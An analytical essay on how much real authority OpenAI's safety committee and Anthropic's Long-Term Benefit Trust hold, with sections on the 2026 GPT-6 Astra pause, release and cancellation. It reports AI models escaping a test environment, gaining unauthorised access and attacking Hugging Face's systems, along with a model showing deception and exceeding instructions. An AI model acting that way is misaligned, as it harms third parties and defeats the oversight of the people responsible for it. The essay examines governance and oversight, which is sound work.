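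The absence of pushback therefore does not establish that the committee can overrule management. Management may have accepted the delays because it respected the committee or knew it would lose, but it may also have wanted the extra time. For instance, if OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had already recommended waiting, the committee's request would only have made that recommendation official. Authority matters most when the two sides disagree, and Kolter's testimony does not show whether the committee would fare better in a serious dispute than the board did in November 2023.

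The informal delays may actually be the better evidence. They imply that the committee conducts a final review before at least some releases, and that these releases waited while management found the answers. As with the Israeli board that postponed its early-retirement vote, this suggests that approval was not automatic. (A less flattering possibility is that management kept submitting incomplete files, and anyone reading them would have noticed.)

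Two formal requests would also be fairly many by the standards of ordinary boards. OpenAI has not published how many releases the committee reviewed between September 2024 and May 2026. If it reviewed 40, an invented figure, it would have formally requested a delay in 5% of cases, twice the average rate at which the Israeli boards voted against their chief executives' proposals. With 20 reviews the rate would be 10%, higher than at any of the eleven companies. But asking for a delay is a milder step than voting against a proposal, so the comparison makes the committee look better than it should.

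Suppose an outsider started with a 30% chance that the committee has real authority. Suppose also, again with made-up figures, that a committee with real authority had a 60% chance of giving its chair something like this to report, and a figurehead committee a 20% chance. The figurehead's chance is that high because management may have wanted the extra time anyway. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the testimony should raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 56%. If Kolter had named the models, and people on the launch teams had confirmed that they wanted to go ahead, the evidence would be stronger but rarer under both explanations. With chances of, say, 40% and 4%, the ratio would be 10 and the estimate would rise from 30% to about 81%.

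### Were the delays visible at the time?

OpenAI publicly delayed one model for safety reasons while Kolter was chair. In July 2025 it indefinitely postponed an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Altman explained that the company could not take the parameters back once it had released them.

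This could plausibly be one of Kolter's two delays, but no public evidence links it to either. If the committee asked for it, outsiders at the time would naturally have credited Altman. If not, they may not have noticed either of the two formal delays.

OpenAI's silence is a little surprising, because evidence of a working safety committee would have helped it answer its critics. It may have had good reasons to keep the details private. Naming a model that needed more work could worry customers, reveal launch plans to competitors or point attackers towards a weakness. Committee members might also speak less freely if they expected publicity, as some newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee apparently did. But these reasons apply only weakly to the number of delays, which Kolter gave in open court without identifying any model.

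### What the critics found in September 2026

The most detailed outside assessment of the committee is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, written by five opponents of the restructuring at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They call the restructuring "a major loss for the public". According to O'Brien, OpenAI had one of them, Nathan Calvin, served with a subpoena at home while it was defending itself against Musk. Even so, Calvin told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice for the job.

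The review assesses 20 commitments from the agreements and rates OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to require safeguards and halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. That rating is arguably generous, because requesting a delay does not prove that the committee could impose one. The review rates another eight commitments, including the committee's contractual approval right, "presumed compliant", usually because there is no public sign of a breach.

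OpenAI has disclosed nothing about that contract, including whether it is still in force. The California agreement describes the right only as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and outsiders do not know what that practice was. Nor has OpenAI publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee may have a say over training runs, internal use of unreleased models and military deals, or only over public launches. The two delayed releases are evidence only about launches. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and what it was told about earlier security failures before OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract, because the agreement requires OpenAI to provide one, so at least one outsider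 may be able to check what the committee's approval covers.

The review also criticises the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. When it came out, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter sat on both boards. According to the review, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published a year after the agreements, adds that D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

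The overlap has a reasonable defence. On safety and security, both boards must consider only the mission, so a director who sits on both should not face conflicting legal duties when a launch is in doubt. Directors of the company probably also know more about what it is doing, whereas complete outsiders might ask for less information, as in the Israeli study. Business ties also do not reliably predict how someone will vote, since D'Angelo was one of the four directors who removed Altman in 2023.

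The defence works only if everyone agrees that a decision is about safety. If management presents a launch as a commercial matter, the company's directors can consider investors' interests, and most of the people best placed to object are those same directors. Someone under a legal duty can also still notice that a delay would hurt a company they own shares in. So the overlap is a weakness, but its size is hard to judge.

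The lack of staff is probably a more serious problem. The committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the hires it has announced are for grantmaking and general operations. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee. Its November 2025 update had already listed staffing for oversight among five indicators to watch over the following year, so the coalition did not pick this complaint after the fact.

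Not For Private Gain also quotes testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and an oversight committee does not necessarily need such staff. The remark is weak evidence about the committee, although it is odd that the chair of both boards did not mention it when describing who ensures safety.

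The committee has no staff of its own, so it has to rely on the company's. In 2024, OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams, and Kolter's testimony suggests that its members do ask for data. But the people supplying the data ultimately report to the executives who want to launch. Part-time directors can send back a file with an obvious gap, but they may not notice that a test with worrying results is missing if nobody has told them the test exists. The old board's outside directors had a more extreme version of this problem with ChatGPT.

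OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General already requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the company and the nonprofit disagree, the nonprofit's board has the final word. So if the committee has no staff, the board has either not asked for any or not insisted. The committee may also have help that OpenAI has never mentioned.

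One of OpenAI's lawyers, Sarah Eddy, told the jury in May that "the non-profit still controls the for-profit" and pointed to the two attorneys general who oversee it, KTVU reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Both claims can be true. The nonprofit's board can appoint and remove the company's directors, which gives it very strong formal authority. Molo was disputing its real authority, and the best public evidence for OpenAI on that point is still a few sentences from Kolter.

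### A second independent director

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain wrote its review, but it named Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He also joined the safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

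Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy the agreements. Delaware's terms, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, required that at least two directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met this requirement, but calls it the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

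Christiano may matter more to the committee than that count suggests. He has evaluated advanced models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he should have a good idea of which tests to ask about. (The OpenAI Foundation said that, in his role as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.) He also has a reputation outside OpenAI to protect. In the Chinese study, better-known directors dissented more often, although new directors dissented less. Even if he was appointed for publicity, he could strengthen the committee, because it would embarrass OpenAI if he resigned and explained why.

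### The annual report

OpenAI also promised "fully public reports at least annually" on the company's progress towards its mission. The agreement sets no exact date, but the restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report would be due around late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, according to Not For Private Gain, and it is unclear whether it has since.

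The report may not reveal much about the committee anyway. The agreement requires OpenAI to demonstrate progress towards its mission but doesn't explicitly require it to cover safety decisions, so a report about grants and new products might comply. Not For Private Gain has asked for much more, including when and how the committee delayed releases, what staff and money it has, and whether its contractual rights would survive a public offering. Even an updated count of delays would be useful, because Kolter's figure stops in May 2026, before the committee had to decide about GPT-6 Astra.

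## OpenAI's Astra decisions of August to September 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Between early August and late September 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, released it, and then cancelled the next version. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) exists to oversee decisions like these. OpenAI explained its reasons at some length but said very little about who made the decisions.

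### Who announced the decisions

OpenAI first warned the public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August. It published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August and *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026) and Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) covered the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

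| Date | Event | Who announced it | Who decided, as stated | Reason given | SAG, SSC or board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Warning that Astra might be Critical; pause in Astra work that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI | "We" | New test results and expert assessments | No mention |
| 18 August | News of a two-week training pause, with the largest run still on hold | OpenAI; chief scientist Jakub Pachocki briefed reporters | "We" | Time to improve monitoring, alignment and security | No mention |
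| 28 August | Restart of the largest run | OpenAI, on 1 September | "We" | New safety and security requirements in place | No mention |
| 1 September | Critical designation | OpenAI | "We" | Further tests, including working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | No mention |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI; president Greg Brockman briefed reporters | "OpenAI leadership" | Safeguards sufficient for launch | SAG, in the system card |
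| 27 September | Report of a further training halt | The Guardian, cited by Jackson | Jackson does not say | Similar safety concerns | No mention by Jackson |
| 28 September | Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal; OpenAI then confirmed it | OpenAI, with no particular body | Deception, and a tendency to exceed instructions | No mention by Jackson |

"We" could mean anyone from the test engineers to the board. The people who explained the decisions to the press were Pachocki, Brockman and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. None of them was on the list of nonprofit directors that Not For Private Gain published in September. But a company would normally send an executive to talk about a model even if a committee had set the release date, so who spoke is poor evidence of who decided.

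Omissions in the shorter posts can also mislead. OpenAI named no deciding body in its safety overview of 3 September. In the full system card, published the same day, it said that an internal report on safeguards had informed the "recommendation" of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that Astra was fit to launch. Someone who read only the overview might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had skipped the SAG. Similarly, OpenAI did not mention the SSC in that sentence of the card, but the committee could still have reviewed the release separately.

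OpenAI also promised the SSC regular reports on "current and future models" in *Update on safety and security practices*, its 2024 post about the committee's review of o1. If OpenAI kept that promise, the SSC received something about Astra, and the company may simply have stopped announcing a routine step.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

The system card matches the usual order under the April 2025 framework, in which the SAG recommends, management decides, and the SSC oversees, so management probably decided to release Astra. OpenAI did not say which executives made up "leadership", whether the SAG had attached conditions, or what the SSC's oversight involved. The SSC may have approved the release in advance or received a summary after the launch.

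The board's role was more prominent in 2023, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* created the SAG to prepare the company's leadership and its board for "the safety decisions they need to make".

According to Not For Private Gain, the 2025 version of the framework did not set out the safeguards that a Critical model would need because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model became Critical. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical without making the update. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had not published one by early September.

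OpenAI had not already written down its safeguards for Critical models, so it had to work out what would be enough while it prepared the launch. This left the SSC without an existing standard to check Astra against. The SSC may have helped to set the new standard, which would have given it more influence than a vote at the end. But if management set the standard alone, the committee could do little more than check whether management had met it.

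### What the committee heard about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was more willing to mention the SSC after the July incident, in which models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a post first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new infrastructure controls "and their impact". A spokesperson said the investigation also had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July the company added that it would discuss the completed review with the SSC and the SAG.

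OpenAI was already putting the controls in place, so the committee may have had nothing to approve at the briefings. Because the company had just acknowledged that the controls slowed its research, the word "impact" suggests that the committee heard about this slowdown. It could then have defended the controls if researchers had pushed to relax them.

Overseeing the investigation would be a larger role if the SSC chose the investigators, set their questions or received the findings first. OpenAI has not said that the SSC did any of these things. After Altman's dismissal, by contrast, OpenAI named the two directors who had chosen the law firm. The security company CrowdStrike helped with the Hugging Face investigation, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour. Their involvement makes the findings easier to trust, but it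 is not evidence that the SSC directed the work.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings published on 26 August, does not mention the SSC, the SAG or the board. It reports that an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Not For Private Gain adds that responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

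Those leaders could not have told the SSC about something they did not know. The committee therefore probably knew little about the problem before the attack, although there is no public record of what it heard. Blue Bell's management received the warnings but apparently did not pass them to the board, whereas some of the warnings at OpenAI seem not to have reached the executives at all. That is less damning for the executives, but it would have left the committee just as uninformed. The committee's power to halt releases would also have been of little use, because the models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

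OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This sensibly lets the people who see an alert first stop the run. A committee of part-time directors could play a larger part in approving restarts, but OpenAI has not said whether the SSC has a role in them.

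### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

The committee's sources of information may also have changed that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report, then added a denial from OpenAI: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial. The OECD's record of the episode treats the disputed disbanding as fact.

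The two sides may disagree partly because they define "team" differently. Both accept that senior staff are responsible for separate areas such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said its research leaders for these areas all report to Jain. For the SSC, this reporting line probably matters more than whether the team still exists. The committee can question one executive about every kind of risk, but it may find it harder to get a second opinion from inside the company.

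### What a costly pause proves

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest run for longer. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the hack at between $4 million and $15 million, but OpenAI has not published a figure for the pause.

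Suppose, with invented figures, that a company willing to make sacrifices for safety had a 40% chance of pausing in OpenAI's position, and an unwilling company had a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is 8, so an outsider who started at 50% would think it 89% likely after the pause that OpenAI was willing to make sacrifices.

The 5% may be too low, because agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, and a company that cared only about money might also have stopped training until it had secured its systems. If the figure is 20%, the estimate rises only from 50% to 67%. The pause is still good evidence of restraint, but weaker than its cost alone would suggest.

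The pause is much weaker evidence about the SSC. Suppose it was 40% likely if the committee has real authority and 36% likely if the committee is a figurehead, because management had plenty of its own reasons to pause. An outsider who thought after Zico Kolter's testimony that the committee was 56% likely to have real authority would then move only to about 59%. The company bore the same expense no matter who insisted on the pause, so the expense doesn't help distinguish the two cases. An email showing that executives had wanted to resume training and the SSC had refused, for example, would be much stronger evidence.

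Part of the August slowdown may not have needed a new decision from anyone senior. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company does not plan to release it. Staff who applied that rule would have paused any work that did not comply. In that case, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote and approved the rule in earlier years.

### Who might have wanted the delay

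The public evidence points most directly to management as the decision-maker. According to Axios, Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do. These statements could also fit a decision that the SSC had forced on management, because OpenAI was presenting the pause as responsible "pacing" and would have had little reason to add that its executives had needed persuading.

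Staff pressure may have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without it. Four people who had worked on safety or ethics at OpenAI had recently departed. Managers had good reason to take the risk of resignations seriously, since employees' threats to resign had helped reverse the board's decision in November 2023. But Freedman was an outsider, and the head of safety systems had announced his departure before the attack on Hugging Face. There is no public sign that employees threatened to leave unless OpenAI paused.

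Government review is a weaker explanation for the initial delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay. If that is accurate, OpenAI planned the delay before telling the government. The administration was still working out how to review models before release, and companies had many unanswered questions about the process. An OpenAI engineer had also described some slowing at a security conference earlier that week, before the Critical warning. The government could still have influenced the September launch date, because OpenAI had promised to let relevant agencies test the model.

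OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A second break-in before the listing would have been embarrassing, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to pause. But a company about to sell shares also wants growing revenue, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw cybersecurity sales as a critical source of it. Because the listing could explain either a pause or a hurried launch, it is hard to test as an explanation. Evidence that bankers or investors had asked for a delay would strengthen the case that the listing led to a pause.

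Several of these pressures probably acted at once, and the SSC could have added another. Kolter said its members had often asked for more data in the past. If they did so again in August, management may have slowed down partly for that reason.

### What 27 days can reveal

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning, which was long enough for part-time directors to read a long file, ask for another test and meet again to discuss the result. But management could equally have done all the work and sent them a summary. The dates therefore rule out much less than those at Comverse and Boeing, which ruled out a proper decision, or at least a prompt response.

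The 27 days also don't measure how long anyone delayed the launch, because OpenAI had not announced an original date. According to Forlini, a spokesperson said only that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly because the company spent extra time on safety.

The start of the 27 days is also slightly uncertain. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion about Astra "last night", but in its 18 August post it dated the determination to 7 August. Perhaps the discussion ran past midnight, or an informal view became official the next morning. The one-day difference hardly matters here, but it shows how loosely a company can date a decision when it does not publish the record.

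Some of the shorter intervals are more useful. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so somebody had made the main safety judgement at least two days before the launch. In the same post, it said it was still running a new wave of red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Those tests may have been an extra check on a well-supported decision. But a bad result would have forced OpenAI to retract a public statement, which put any committee that had yet to approve the launch in a poor position.

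Outside testers were also short of time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but according to the system card, it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, such urgency shifts real authority towards the people who already know the most, and here those people worked for OpenAI.

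Later evidence was less favourable to Astra than OpenAI's own tests. According to Jackson, the institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If the SSC did approve the launch, it may have made a real decision based on incomplete evidence.

OpenAI had promised to discuss its completed review of the Hugging Face incident with the SSC and the SAG, but its posts of 26 August and 1 September give no date for that meeting. This missing date matters most because OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its findings. If the meeting came before the restart, the SSC had a chance to object, but if it came afterwards, the SSC was discussing the lessons of the incident with the run already under way.

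### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Ray, Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

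The cancellation was a clearer sacrifice than the August pause because OpenAI gave up a planned product. The news broke the day before DevDay, its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety concerns. OpenAI also didn't announce the cancellation itself, as it probably would have if it were a stunt. However, OpenAI said it would still use the same underlying model for future versions of GPT-6.

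Jackson, arguing that governments should make such choices, called the cancellation OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision". That doesn't tell us who decided inside the company. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or only explained it. If the framework worked as written, the SAG advised against release and management agreed, so the SSC had nothing left to halt. Management may also have cancelled the model because it expected the SSC to refuse. The public announcement would have been the same in both cases.

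No public evidence connects Paul Christiano to the decision, although he had joined the SSC 19 days earlier. Managers may still have prepared more carefully for a committee with a new technical expert.

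## Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's safety committee can, on paper, halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mostly indirectly, through its main power, which is to choose a majority of the company's directors. It has a formal say in whether a model is safe enough to release only in special cases. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether the trust has used its main power, because the directors' names are public, but they will find it much harder to learn whether those directors have changed any decision about a model.

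### How the trust works

In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the schedule for these elections as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each increase would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

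The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five, including Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, but they make the final choice.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained of the original five trustees. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced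 in January, was no longer listed. With this much turnover, trustees may struggle to build up knowledge of the company.

A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information that is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The right is broad, but the trustees need to know what to ask for, and at least two of them run other organisations.

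Morley and colleagues also listed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

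### Choosing directors and deciding on releases

If the trustees learned that management was about to release a model they considered dangerous, in most cases they could not forbid it. They could raise their objections with the chief executive or ask the directors they had elected to step in. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new board could order the chief executive to stop the release, or dismiss him.

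All this takes time, and the trust has not always filled seats quickly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning about it publicly. The trustees would presumably move faster in an emergency, but replacing directors suits a long disagreement about the company's direction better than a dispute about next week's launch.

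The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, loops reported. Notice gives the trustees a chance to act through their directors but does not let them veto the action.

In its notice of Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That is true only indirectly. The company claimed less when it introduced the trust, saying that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, but that the trust might instead ensure that leaders had incentives to evaluate future models carefully.

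The trust comes closest to deciding on a release under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report, but only when the report's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

Anthropic published a redacted Risk Report in August 2026, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to as an example of informing the public. If the report relied heavily on marginal risk, the policy required explicit approval from both the board and the trust, and a date and a vote for each would be useful evidence. If it didn't, the trustees had no decision to make, however carefully they may have read the report.

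The trust may also be able to intervene by requesting an outside review of Risk Reports, according to *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post and a weak source for this. If that is right, a published request would be better evidence than most appointments, because it would show that the trustees doubted a particular document. The trust also contributed a closing commentary to the *Public Benefit Report* that Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year. A commentary in a company's own report is strong evidence of independence only when it contradicts the company.

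### The directors it has elected

| Director | Evidence that the trust chose them | When they joined | On the board on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | Shah credited the trust with the appointment | About two years before he resigned in May 2026 | No |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Shah credited the trust with the appointment | By January 2026 | Yes |
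| Vas Narasimhan, of the drug company Novartis | loops lists him among the trust's directors | By October 2026 | Yes |
| Chris Liddell, a former White House official | loops inferred it, because the other groups' seats were full | By October 2026 | Yes |

Oddly, Anthropic did not mention in its announcement that the trust had appointed Liddell, even though electing directors is the trust's main job.

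An appointment shows that the trustees used their formal authority and that the company accepted the result. It is weak evidence of real authority, because management may have suggested the name or been happy with it anyway. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are experienced leaders of the sort that any large company preparing to sell shares would like to recruit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong trust had a 90% chance of making such appointments and a figurehead trust had an 80% chance. An outsider who initially gave the trust a 30% chance of having real authority should then raise that estimate to only about 33%. An appointment that management had opposed would be much more informative. So would the removal of a director, but Kreps resigned, and he was presumed to have a conflict of interest.

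His empty seat left the trust's directors without a majority. In early October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. With one of those empty, there were three trust-elected directors and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei's side would have won if the two groups had disagreed. In its share-listing documents, Anthropic described the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which is true even when some seats are empty.

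The trust may also have been slow to use its full power earlier. Judging by an excerpt on Longterm Wiki, the last step of the schedule in an older version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation seems to have taken effect by November 2024. When Shah described the trust's appointments in January 2026, he named only Kreps and Hastings. If they were the only two, the trust had gone more than a year without appointing the majority of directors it was entitled to. Perhaps the trustees were content with the board, or could not find the right person. Either way, an outsider who knew only the rules would have overestimated how many directors the trust had appointed.

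### The argument that the trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the trust concerned its secrecy. The blog AI Lab Watch argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust was able to do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic had not published how large a supermajority they needed. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. They might not need to vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers might avoid a confrontation.

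AI Lab Watch then argued that Anthropic had little to lose by publishing the percentages, so its refusal suggested that the terms were embarrassing. This was the least convincing step in the argument. Companies keep many agreements private out of habit or because investors want them private, and a company with respectable terms might have done the same. But AI Lab Watch was right to put the burden of proof on Anthropic. As one reader commented on the post, few boards are very effective, so outsiders should expect mediocrity until they see significant evidence to the contrary.

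Some of the missing numbers came out later. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the older certificate gave stockholders two ways to change the trust's powers. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities among the founders and the preferred stockholders. The 75% threshold later rose to 85%, although the wiki's pages differ on whether this happened in November 2024 or a year later.

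The trust was only as safe as the easier of the two routes to changing it. Under an 85% threshold, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes can block a change, but a stockholder who cannot reach 85% can try the other route. To judge how safe the trust was, an outsider would have needed to know both thresholds and who owned which shares.

Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026. Loops found no provision in the new version that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement, also private at the time, might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

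### What the listing documents revealed

That changed on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing included the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits, so the complaint that outsiders cannot read the trust's terms is out of date. Anthropic deserves only modest credit, because a company that lists its shares has little choice about publishing its main governance documents. The exhibits are still better evidence than a blog post, since false statements in them can carry legal liability.

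Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
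| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The general matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can therefore fill a minority of the board seats, and the trust can fill the majority. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their share of the votes, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire.

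In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch was therefore right that others could override the trustees, but the danger comes mainly from the founders and employees rather than from Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares carry almost no votes. Founders and employees are less likely than outside investors to care only about profit, but the trust is supposed to check their decisions.

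OpenAI's staff had no formal vote when they forced their board to back down in November 2023. Anthropic's employees would have one, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor, as Rijo reported. If the trust tried to replace directors to stop a release that both the founders and the staff wanted, the trustees would have to expect to lose. The trustees would be much safer if employees were divided, because the founders alone apparently cannot overrule them.

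The trust's position should also strengthen with time. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He adds that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which fits its recent choice of trustees. This is less of a problem when the trustees choose directors than when they review a technical safety file, which they must also do whenever a Risk Report needs their approval.

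Another reader of AI Lab Watch's post distinguished between governance that is "ineffective by design" and governance that is ineffective in practice. The listing documents resolve much of the concern about design. The trust can elect most of the board, Amazon and Google cannot easily remove that power, and the founders would need help to remove it. The documents are much less useful for judging practice, because they describe rights and not how anyone has used them. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors, although it can still choose to follow them.

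### The training delay of November 2026

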